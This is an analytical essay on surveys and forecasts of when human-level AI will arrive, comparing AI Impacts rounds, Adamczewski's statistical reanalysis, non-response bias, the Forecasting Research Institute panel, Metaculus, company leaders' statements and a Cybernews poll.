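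The wording also affects the comparison between the two polls. The date was 2040 in the 2012–13 poll and 2047 in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the later figure includes respondents who named probabilities. Among those who named years, as everyone did in 2012–13, the 2023 date was also 2040. That date was for machines that beat people at every task, whereas Müller and Bostrom had asked about machines that match a typical human in most professions. The polls differ in their samples and in how they combine answers, so the match between the two years is partly luck. Still, on the most similar questions available, researchers in 2023 gave the same date for a considerably harder achievement.

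### What the surveys ask about an intelligence explosion

None of the dates so far is for a singularity, but AI Impacts has also asked respondents what would happen after HLMI. In one question, it presented a version of Good's argument, in which AI systems that do nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

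*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 29 percent of respondents in 2016 rated it likely or quite likely, 21 percent gave it about an even chance, and 50 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was an even chance, defined as a probability of 41 to 60 percent.

Respondents also answered two questions about the first two and thirty years after HLMI. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would have sped up dramatically within two years and an 80 percent chance within thirty. For AI "vastly better" than people at all professions, the medians were 10 and 60 percent. The 60 percent figure was up from 50 percent in 2016, and the other three were unchanged. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given 10 and 75 percent to a similar question, so the AI Impacts respondents agreed with them about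 the first two years but were more doubtful about the following decades.

If HLMI arrived in 2047, these answers would mean a 10 percent chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2049 and a 60 percent chance by 2077. Grace and her co-authors conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but considered one a substantial possibility. Opinions about an explosion changed little between 2016 and 2023, even though the expected date for HLMI moved fourteen years earlier.

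### Whether researchers changed their minds

Between 2016 and 2024 the HLMI date moved 19 years earlier. Because eight years also passed, the wait shrank by 27 years, from 45 to 18. If the wait had stayed constant, as in the familiar pattern in which human-level AI always seems to be about 25 years away, the date would have moved later, to 2069. The date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years in the fourteen months to October 2023, and another five by December 2024.

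AI Impacts used nearly identical questions and the same mixture of forms in each round, so any wording effect that makes every round's date too early or too late by a similar amount will largely cancel out when rounds are compared. The surveys are therefore probably better evidence about the direction of opinion than about the date itself, since the two forms of the HLMI question give dates 17 years apart, more than the shift between 2022 and 2023. Even the later of the two 2023 dates, 2057 from respondents who named probabilities, was earlier than the combined 2022 date of 2060.

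Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the big shift. Grace and her co-authors compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of respondents who named years, using Yuen's test, which discards the most extreme answers before comparing averages. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference as large as the one they found would turn up in about one in ten thousand surveys for HLMI and about five in a thousand for FAOL.

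A statistical test of this kind shows that the two groups of respondents differed, but not why. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round, so the surveys do not follow the same people. The 2023 round also added four venues. Grace and her co-authors found that authors from these venues held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML.

Other changes in the sample could have contributed. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a rising share of them would bring the date forward even if nobody changed their mind. But this could explain only a small part of the 13-year shift, since even going from no such respondents to only such respondents would have moved the date by about 11 years.

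That leaves a real change of opinion as the most plausible explanation, and new AI systems are an obvious possible cause. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and then the more capable model GPT-4, and other companies released competing systems. Two well-publicised open letters on the dangers of AI also appeared in those months. We can't tell from the timing whether researchers had learned something about the difficulty of HLMI or had been caught up in the public excitement.

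The rest of the 2023 answers suggest that the revision was uneven. For the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. Most of those tasks were expected within ten years, so there was less room for a large shift. For 15 of the 18 tasks from 2016 whose dates can be compared, respondents in the later rounds gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had, even though they expected HLMI sooner. Among the four occupations in the questionnaire, the dates for automating surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople also moved later than in 2016, and only the date for AI researchers moved earlier.

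Researchers may have become less optimistic about robots and more optimistic about software that does intellectual work, but that would not explain why they brought forward a milestone that requires both. Nor did more of them report that their own field was speeding up. The share who said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their area than in the first was 67 percent in 2016, 56 percent in 2022 and 60 percent in 2023.

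The FAOL dates are even harder to interpret, because they moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in a single year. Only a minority of each sample received the FAOL questions, and the first two samples were small. When an average curve rises slowly, a small change in the probabilities also moves the 50 percent date a long way. If a curve gains a third of a percentage point a year around the middle, lowering it by ten points delays the date by thirty years. The drop from 2164 to 2116 may therefore reflect a smaller change of opinion than it appears to. The 10 percent date for FAOL was later in 2023 than in 2016, although the 50 percent date was earlier.

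The comparison between 2023 and 2024 is simpler in one respect, because both rounds drew on the same six venues. But the mix of researchers who publish there may have changed. Portfolio reports that the companies building the most advanced systems have published less and less at these venues in recent years, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than others do, the measured shift of five years understates the real one.

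AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later. The date of 2042 is thus the newest in the series, but it reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024. Researchers' estimates had shifted by thirteen years in the fourteen months before October 2023, and the series has no data on how far they shifted in the 21 months after the last questionnaire.

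## How thousands of answers become one year

Grace and colleagues calculated their published dates from the 2023 survey by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaging the curves. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the same answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), a report on AI Impacts' website. He changed both steps and combined the questions about tasks and occupations. His 50 percent date was 2073, compared with the original 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labor (FAOL).

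### From three points to a curve

Half of the respondents named years and the other half named probabilities, so the raw answers can't simply be averaged. Fitting a curve to each person's three points gives a probability for every year, which makes the two halves comparable. The longest period in the questions also differed, at 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it so that rounds could be compared.

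Before fitting the curves, Grace and her co-authors discarded incomplete answers and those in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible. These and a few smaller exclusions removed less than 8 percent of almost 18,000 answers. The researchers replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100 million years.

They then used the gamma distribution. If *t* is the number of years after the survey, the probability that the milestone has been reached by then is

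F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ xᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx, with the integral running from 0 to t/θ.

Γ(*k*) is the same integral taken from 0 to infinity, so F starts at 0 and rises towards 1. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling θ doubles the time needed to reach any given probability. If the shape *k* is small, the curve climbs at once and then levels off slowly, while a large *k* keeps it near zero for a while before it climbs quickly.

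For each respondent, a computer searches for the *k* and θ that bring the curve closest to the three points. If the respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, it minimises the squared error

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, *k* and θ, so it can pass through two points but usually not through a third. Among respondents who named years for HLMI, the median answers were 5 years for a 10 percent chance, 20 years for 50 percent and 50 years for 90 percent. Suppose one person gave exactly those answers. Changing θ multiplies every wait by the same factor, so the ratio of 20 to 5 depends only on *k*, which must be about 1.5. The 20-year answer then sets θ at about 17. The resulting curve reaches 90 percent after a little over 52 years instead of 50.

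That is close to her answer of 50. But if she had said 100 years, the same curve would be at 99 percent by then. Any gamma curve closer to her third point would miss at least one of the others.

### Why the choice of curve hardly matters

Adamczewski objects to both the gamma distribution and the squared error. Earlier analysts never explained why they chose the gamma, and he knows of no strong argument for it. Most of the fits are acceptable, but he judges more than 15 percent of them extremely poor. In the worst cases the curve matches two points and misses the third, which is always the 10 or 90 percent point.

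One respondent, for example, gave the milestone a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98 percent. The respondent's odds were 9 to 1, and the curve's were roughly 7,000 to 1. Squared error hardly penalises this, because it treats a miss of ten percentage points in the same way wherever it occurs. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which adds up the following for the three points, with *p* as the respondent's probability and *q* as the curve's:

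−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

Log loss penalises false certainty much more heavily than squared error does. If a fit changes someone's probability from 90 to 99.98 percent, squared error penalises that about as much as a change from 50 to 60 percent. Log loss penalises the first change about 26 times as much as the second, counting only the loss above that of a perfect fit.

The objection is sound, but it makes almost no difference to the published dates. When Adamczewski refitted the gamma curves with the log loss, the average curve hardly moved. He also tried other standard distributions and "flexible" curves, which pass exactly through all three points and so need no loss function. These changed the average only slightly more. He used the flexible curves for his main result. Their mathematics is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can check how he used them.

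Adamczewski says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small. It is probably small partly because most of the gamma fits were acceptable, and the bad ones were wrong at the ends of the forecast rather than in the middle.

### Mean or median

How the curves are combined matters much more. For each year, Grace and her co-authors took the mean of all respondents' probabilities, while Adamczewski took the median.

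Suppose three respondents give a milestone a 5, 20 and 90 percent chance of arriving by 2040. The mean is about 38 percent and the median is 20 percent. The table extends this invented example to 2100.

| By the year | Ana | Ben | Carla | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 5% | 20% | 90% | 38% | 20% |
| 2050 | 12% | 39% | 99% | 50% | 39% |
| 2060 | 18% | 50% | 100% | 56% | 50% |
| 2080 | 30% | 80% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
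| 2100 | 40% | 95% | 100% | 78% | 95% |

From the same answers, the mean reaches 50 percent in 2050 and the median in 2060. Carla's confidence pulls the mean up in the early years. Ana's doubts hold it down later, so it is still below 80 percent in 2100, although the median reached that level in 2080. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey. In each case, the median started below the mean and later overtook it, so the median gave a more confident forecast.

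Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would not work. Among respondents who named a year for FAOL, the mean wait for a 50 percent chance was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. About three answers of "never", each entered as 100 million years, would produce that mean. A milder form of the same problem put the mean 41 years after the median in Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 poll. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who also fitted gamma curves, encountered it in their 2018 survey, where some participants explained that they had given extreme answers to mean "never".

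Averaging probabilities limits how much "never" answers can distort the result. Someone who answers "never" has a probability close to zero in every relevant year, whether the answer is coded as a million years or 100 million. Grace and her co-authors report that the exact number made no difference to their results.

With medians, the analyst gets the same result from combining years or probabilities. If the median probability reaches 50 percent in 2060, half of the respondents' individual curves have reached 50 percent by then, so 2060 is also the median of their years. Adamczewski chose the median only for this convenience. He calls the mean a reasonable option and rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low".

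The mean is the right figure for someone who has no idea which respondent to trust and would pick one at random. It also reflects how sure people are. If Carla lowered her 2040 estimate from 90 to 25 percent, the mean would fall from 38 to 17 percent, while the median would stay at 20. But this also lets a few overconfident or careless people move the mean, whereas the median depends only on which answer falls in the middle.

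Adamczewski considered one other method, the geometric mean of the odds, which some specialists in combining forecasts recommend. It gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If one person says 10 percent and another says 1 percent, the ordinary mean is 5.5 percent. If the second person says 0.1 percent instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05 percent, even though her forecast is a tenth of what it was. The geometric method gives 3.2 percent in the first case and 1.0 percent in the second.

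This method fails on the survey data because many respondents' curves are practically at 0 or 100 percent, and a single such value can determine the whole result. Adamczewski could apply it only after capping the extremes. When he raised every probability below 10 percent to 10 and lowered every probability above 90 percent to 90, the result roughly matched the ordinary mean. He thinks these caps are too severe, because half of the respondents had been asked specifically for their 10 and 90 percent dates.

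Using medians does not remove the effect of question form either. Among respondents who named years for HLMI, the median wait for a 50 percent chance was 20 years, while among those who named probabilities, the median probability at 40 years was 50 percent. This is the same twofold difference as with the averaged curves.

The first of those medians is 20 years from 2023, or 2043. It is most directly comparable to the 2040 date from 2012–13, which was also a median of the years respondents named.

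### What moved the date to 2073

The first two rows of this table show Adamczewski's recalculation by the original method, and the third shows his preferred result.

| Milestone and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL: gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled: flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His FAOL date is 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116, and he does not explain the difference. He wrote new code for the whole analysis because the old code was a set of notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order.

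Pooling the two questions explains the move from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski notes that when HLMI and FAOL are kept apart, his method gives nearly the same 50 percent dates as the original. In a rough calculation that connects the dates in the first two rows with straight lines, the mean of the HLMI and FAOL curves reaches 50 percent in about 2080, so pooling would have moved the date by decades even without the switch to medians.

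The switch mainly affected the earlier and later dates. In 2110, the HLMI curve is at 80 percent and the FAOL curve is at 50, so their mean is 65 percent. The pooled median had reached 80 percent by 2103. In 2037, the HLMI curve is at about 31 percent on the same straight lines and the published FAOL curve is at 10 percent, so their mean reaches 20 percent at about that time, while the pooled median doesn't reach 20 percent until 2048.

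Adamczewski's forecast therefore looks fairly precise, with only 55 years between the 20 and 80 percent dates, because of the choice he is least confident in. The original method gives a gap of 79 years for HLMI alone and 792 years for FAOL, because the mean can't reach 80 percent while more than a fifth of the respondents stay close to zero. The 80 percent date for FAOL, 2843, mainly reflects the views of the most sceptical respondents.

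AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends the report and its new code, which Adamczewski writes that the group plans to use for later rounds. Another post about his results is titled *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. That title is fair to readers who had heard only the HLMI date. But the reanalysis uses only existing answers, and its 50 percent date is later mainly because it counts the FAOL answers, which Grace and her co-authors had already published. Its 80 percent date is seven years earlier than the original 80 percent date for HLMI.

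### How far respondents differ

Any single curve hides how much the respondents disagree. In the pooled data, the middle half of the probabilities they gave ranged from 1 to 60 percent for automation by 2048, and from 25 to 100 percent for automation by 2103.

Some of this range comes from the wording, because the pool includes both milestones and both forms of the question. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. But people who answered the same question also disagreed widely. Among those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30 percent, and the middle 70 percent of answers ran from 4 to 75 percent. Even for the full automation of retail sales by 2043, a much less ambitious milestone, the middle half of answers ran from 30 to 90 percent.

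The FAOL answers are also polarised. Adamczewski found that, for 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100 percent. The average in that period is about 50 percent, but relatively few respondents in either group would have given that number themselves. The form of the question may have contributed to this split. Respondents who named years gave FAOL a median 50 percent chance within 70 years, while those who named probabilities gave it only 10 percent within 50 years. The HLMI answers also varied widely, but they did not split into two groups.

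In the original papers' charts, the narrow band around the average curve is a 95 percent bootstrap interval. It shows how much the mean might have differed if different people had happened to respond, rather than the range of opinion. To calculate it, an analyst repeatedly draws a random sample of the same size from the actual respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the mean curve each time. The band contains 95 percent of these curves.

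The interval narrows as a survey grows, even if the respondents agree no more than before. Probabilities can't have a standard deviation above 50 percentage points, so the interval could extend at most about 2.4 points either side of the mean for the 1,714 people who answered on HLMI in 2023, and about 4.6 points for the 461 who answered in 2022. Grace and her co-authors warn beside their chart that the narrower band in 2023 reflects the larger sample, not a convergence of views. Adamczewski notes that a band wide enough to hold 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

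He would replace the bootstrap band with a shaded area showing the middle half of respondents, the change he is most confident about. It would help readers more than any refinement of the average. Even with a million respondents, the mean would be almost exact, but a randomly chosen researcher could still be almost certain that automation will happen by 2048 or almost certain that it won't.

Adamczewski also advises against quoting only the 50 percent year. He suggests saying that automation is unlikely (20 percent) by 2048 but probable (80 percent) by 2103. This is better than a single date because it shows that the forecast is a range. His shortest version, that automation will most likely become feasible between those years, is less satisfactory because it leaves out the 40 percent chance that automation comes before 2048, after 2103 or never.

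### One date or two

Whether 2073 is a better answer than 2047 and 2116 depends on HLMI and FAOL being the same event. Adamczewski thinks they are close enough to count as two wordings of one question, though his confidence in pooling them is only "moderate". He also argues on practical grounds that people will remember one number whatever the researchers publish, and that if there are two, they can pick the one that suits them. His check of scholarly citations suggests that they mostly pick the HLMI date, which leaves out the answers of everyone who was asked about occupations.

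Readers may misunderstand the two dates even when both are published. Sarma and colleagues' mistake about economic deployment makes a 69-year gap look natural when it should be puzzling.

Adamczewski adds that Grace and her co-authors already pool answers that differ because of wording. If averaging over wordings is wrong, they should also have reported separate dates for the two forms of the question, 2040 and 2057, instead of a single 2047.

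The two forms of the HLMI question are about the same event, but the case for pooling HLMI with FAOL is weaker than it looks, because only the HLMI questions assumed that science would continue undisrupted. Pooling them mixes a forecast for an undisrupted world with a forecast for the world as it is, so the result is not a forecast for either.

The pooled date also depends on how much weight each question gets. AI Impacts put the HLMI question to more than twice as many people as the FAOL question. Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight, which is a sensible choice. Counting each respondent once instead would change the result of the rough straight-line calculation from 2080 to about 2068.

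On balance, the separate dates are more informative, as long as they always appear together. The 69-year gap between them is one of the survey's main findings about how reliable the answers are, and reporting only the pooled date, 2073, hides it. If there is room for only one number, the pooled date is more useful than 2047.

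## Who answers, who does not, and what other groups say

Survey results cover only the people who replied, however the answers are averaged. About one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in December 2024 replied. The respondents probably included too few staff from the companies that build the most advanced systems, who may expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than academics do. Other groups, asked about other events, have given dates from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, and some researchers think AGI already exists.

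### Invitations and replies

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at one of the six venues in 2023, according to Portfolio. This rule prevents the organisers from choosing people whose opinions they already know. But it leaves out anyone who does not publish at those venues, so the survey probably gives too little weight to the leading AI companies, and a higher response rate would not correct that.

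Of those invited, 2,052 replied, or 10 percent, compared with 15 percent in 2023 and 17 percent in 2022. Suppose half of the respondents think HLMI will arrive by 2042. The share of everyone invited who think so could then be anywhere from 5 percent, if all the non-respondents disagree, to 95 percent, if they all agree. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out takes some evidence about the non-respondents.

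That evidence matters more than the response rate. For a simple average of dates, the error from non-response is

error = (1 − r) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average),

where *r* is the response rate. If non-respondents expected HLMI ten years later than respondents did, a survey with a 15 percent response would put the date 8.5 years too early, and one with a 10 percent response would put it 9 years too early. The fall from 15 to 10 percent therefore does little harm by itself. If the two groups held the same opinions, even a 1 percent response would cause no bias.

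A response rate of 10 percent is not unusual either. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 percent but predicted a rate of about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

### How AI Impacts tested for bias

For the 2023 round, Grace and her co-authors tried to attract people regardless of their opinions. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They sent at least four reminders and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. In an earlier pilot, people who were offered money replied much more often.

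They then looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

These differences bias the date only if the groups also disagree about when HLMI will arrive. Respondents' forecasts did not differ significantly by citation count or years in the field. But each comparison divided only about 200 people into four groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

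Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They were also less likely to reply, which could have distorted the result. About 39 percent of the HLMI respondents with a known region had studied in Asia. If such people were 84 percent as likely as average to reply, they made up about 46 percent of those invited (0.39 ÷ 0.84). By this rough calculation, restoring the missing 7 percentage points would move the average date less than a year earlier (0.07 × 11 ≈ 0.8).

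The shortage of industry researchers is harder to assess. Grace and her co-authors found that most of the characteristics they checked had no significant association with beliefs about HLMI. But "industry" is a broad category that groups a data scientist at a bank with someone training the newest model at OpenAI. The comparison also leaves out people who were never invited.

### The critics and the reply

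Critics have mostly objected to the survey's findings on human extinction, and only indirectly to its dates. One reader, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post that summarised the 2023 results, argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risks may never have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* highlighted the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research.

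In October 2025, Katja Grace replied to such criticisms in a Q&A for AI Impacts. She wrote that 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and she took this as evidence that the questions about extinction had not driven many sceptics away. About 15 percent of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, most of them probably before the third page, where extinction first came up. In 2022, Grace had also sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of organisations known for their concern about AI, and all got similar response rates. She added that funding for this kind of work was easy to find and that much of it went to the respondents, to reduce the bias that critics suspected.

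Her strongest evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of machines that surpass human intelligence. Their median estimate for the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents, so people who took the survey because the risk worried them can't have produced that median.

This check covers only extinction risk, and Grace does not report one for the dates. Someone with no interest in extinction may still have a strong opinion about whether HLMI is near. Only 7.6 percent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, which is the best evidence that committed enthusiasts were not a large part of the sample.

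Grace accepts that some people refuse to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 the survey gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had not taken part. Only twelve used it, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. From these replies she estimates that such objections could account for about 10 percent of non-respondents, though she doubts the figure is that high. Even if it were, and the objectors' dates averaged fifty years later than everyone else's, the average for all those invited would be only about four and a half years later than the respondents' (0.9 × 0.1 × 50).

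She concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the additional respondents give different answers. That would be a better test than comparing demographics, because it would measure the opinions of people who normally refuse.

### Differences between regions

In all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. The difference was largest in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on that round, reports that the Asian group expected a 50 percent chance of HLMI in 30 years (2046) and the North American group in 74 years (2090). The 2016 headline date of 2061 was an average across these groups.

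The 11-year difference in 2023 is between the Asian group and all other respondents, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier gap, but it suggests that the regions have moved closer together. Both groups answered the same questions, so different definitions can't explain the gap unless people from different regions understood the wording differently.

The gap in these figures does not show that Chinese laboratories expect HLMI before American ones do. The figures group people by where they studied rather than where they work, and many researchers with first degrees from China or India work at American companies and universities. The Asian group also includes Japan, South Korea and other countries with their own AI industries.

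### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, therefore asks a broader group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading companies and policy experts. The institute picks people whom policymakers would want to consult. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

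The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median year for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists.

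This condition makes the forecasts look earlier than they are. If there is an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, and in half of those cases it arrives by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40 percent. If the other 40 percent is spread evenly between 2050 and 2100, the overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2062. This is an approximation, because medians from different questions do not combine exactly, but the unconditional date is certainly later than 2050 for someone who holds both median views.

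The panel's date is also later than the AI Impacts results would suggest. The institute's definition leaves out mainly physical occupations, such as plumbing, which HLMI includes, so the panel should have given an earlier date than 2042, the HLMI date from December 2024. Its experts gave a later one, even though they answered sixteen months afterwards. One possible reason is the word "occupation", since the AI Impacts respondents who were asked about occupations gave 2098. The panel also includes economists and policy experts, who may see more obstacles than computer scientists do.

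In the same survey, the institute also asked about something easier to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software task a system can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The institute asked when a system would complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, although most superforecasters presumably know less about AI.

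### The dispute over the panel's scenarios

An earlier question to the same panel led to a public dispute. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, develops new cures for cancer and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute reported that experts, on average, gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent.

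*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected first to the choice of scenarios. Even under "slow progress", AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a song as good as one from a major record label, so respondents could not choose a future in which AI barely improved. The critic thought this might have pushed them towards predicting faster progress, because people tend to treat the options they are given as the reasonable range.

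The second objection was that the institute had asked for expected vote shares rather than probabilities. Its question was what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Suppose one forecaster sees a 23 percent chance of a breakthrough so dramatic that every panellist would choose "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to choose it. Her expected share, averaged over the two cases, is 23 percent. A second forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both give the same answer, although only the first thinks rapid progress is possible.

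One of the report's authors defended the question. Respondents had to choose the best match, so someone who expected almost no progress could still choose "slow", and some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The unusual wording also let the institute reward accuracy by counting the panel's votes, since nobody can settle objectively which scenario occurred. He agreed, however, that the published description needed the words "best matching".

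After further criticism, the institute changed the report in December 2025. The report now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to say that the world most resembles the rapid scenario. The institute made the same correction to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel.

The critic was right about what the percentages mean, and the correction matters for anyone who has quoted the old version. It does not undermine the dates of 2050 and 2047. The AGI question also depends on what the panel will agree on, but the answer is the probability that most members will agree.

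### Forecasting platforms and independent forecasters

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit and update forecasts. Grace and colleagues report that its median date for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in early 2025. In July 2026, the site's own list of AGI questions showed October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The expected wait was about six years both at the start of 2025 and in the middle of 2026, although AI systems improved a great deal in between.

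The Metaculus question on general AI requires a single system to hold a two-hour conversation without judges detecting that it is a machine, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on tests of general knowledge and programming. A system might do all of this and still be unable to do most jobs. An easier version of the question, which requires no robotics, had a median forecast of August 2028.

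Other judgement-based forecasts gave later dates. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put its median for AGI at 2043. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra gave 2040 for transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, had given 2060 in 2021. The year 2040 in a strategy paper may therefore be Cotra's personal estimate of a different event rather than a survey result.

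Some forecasters use explicit models instead. One model compares the computing power needed to train an AI system with that used by biological brains, and its median date was 2052. Another estimates when people could simulate an entire human brain and gives 2064. Some others reach a 50 percent probability only after 2100. Grace and her co-authors note that these models may rest on different assumptions from judgement-based forecasts, and that forecasts of AGI and of transformative AI are not interchangeable.

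The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for a much earlier date. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI systems surpass the best human programmers early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. When it published the scenario, the group considered 2027 the most likely year, but its members' medians were somewhat later. A forecast can peak in one year and still have more than half of its probability in later years.

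### What company leaders expect

The leaders of AI companies generally expect faster progress than the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert does, but their statements are often about automating AI research rather than AGI. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028, which places his median in 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target, not a forecast, and a company may announce a target it expects to miss.

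Both dates are compatible with a survey median in the 2040s, because companies could automate AI research well before machines can do all other work. The forecasts conflict only if automating AI research quickly leads to machines that can do the rest, as one would expect from Good's argument.

### The Cybernews poll

A small Cybernews poll from October 2026 gives some of the earliest dates. The publication questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report on the Romanian technology site Playtech, gives the definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for.

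By that definition, 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed. Another 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five years, while 3.9 percent thought it impossible. Counting everyone else as expecting it later puts the median answer at three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031.

The 22.3 percent is 23 people. Even if the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 31 percent. Playtech warns that the poll does not represent a scientific consensus and does not give a response rate. The poll counts people who have written preprints, which are not peer reviewed, so its standard for who qualifies as a researcher is lower than in the AI Impacts surveys. Of the respondents, 43.7 percent came from Europe, 26.2 percent from Asia and 21.4 percent from North America.

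Some answers also suggest that respondents interpreted the terms loosely. About 6 percent, or six people, thought superintelligence already existed, although the poll defined it as far exceeding the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. 52.4 percent thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66 percent said that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, at least 19 people must have given both answers. They may expect the breakthrough soon, but any of them who said AGI already exists contradicted themselves.

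In the same poll, 26.2 percent of respondents thought recursive self-improvement, the process at the centre of Good's argument, was already happening. Slightly fewer thought AGI already existed.

### What the groups disagree about

The table lists the most recent median from each group that gave one.

| Group and date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
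| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes tests of conversation, assembly, knowledge and programming | 2032 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | An AI system builds its successor without people | 2028 |
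| Cybernews respondents, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |

With some exceptions, forecasts that give earlier dates are for less demanding events. Matching a well-trained person on many intellectual tasks is a much lower standard than beating people at everything. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 round, Zvi Mowshowitz called HLMI "a very high bar" because it includes all physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

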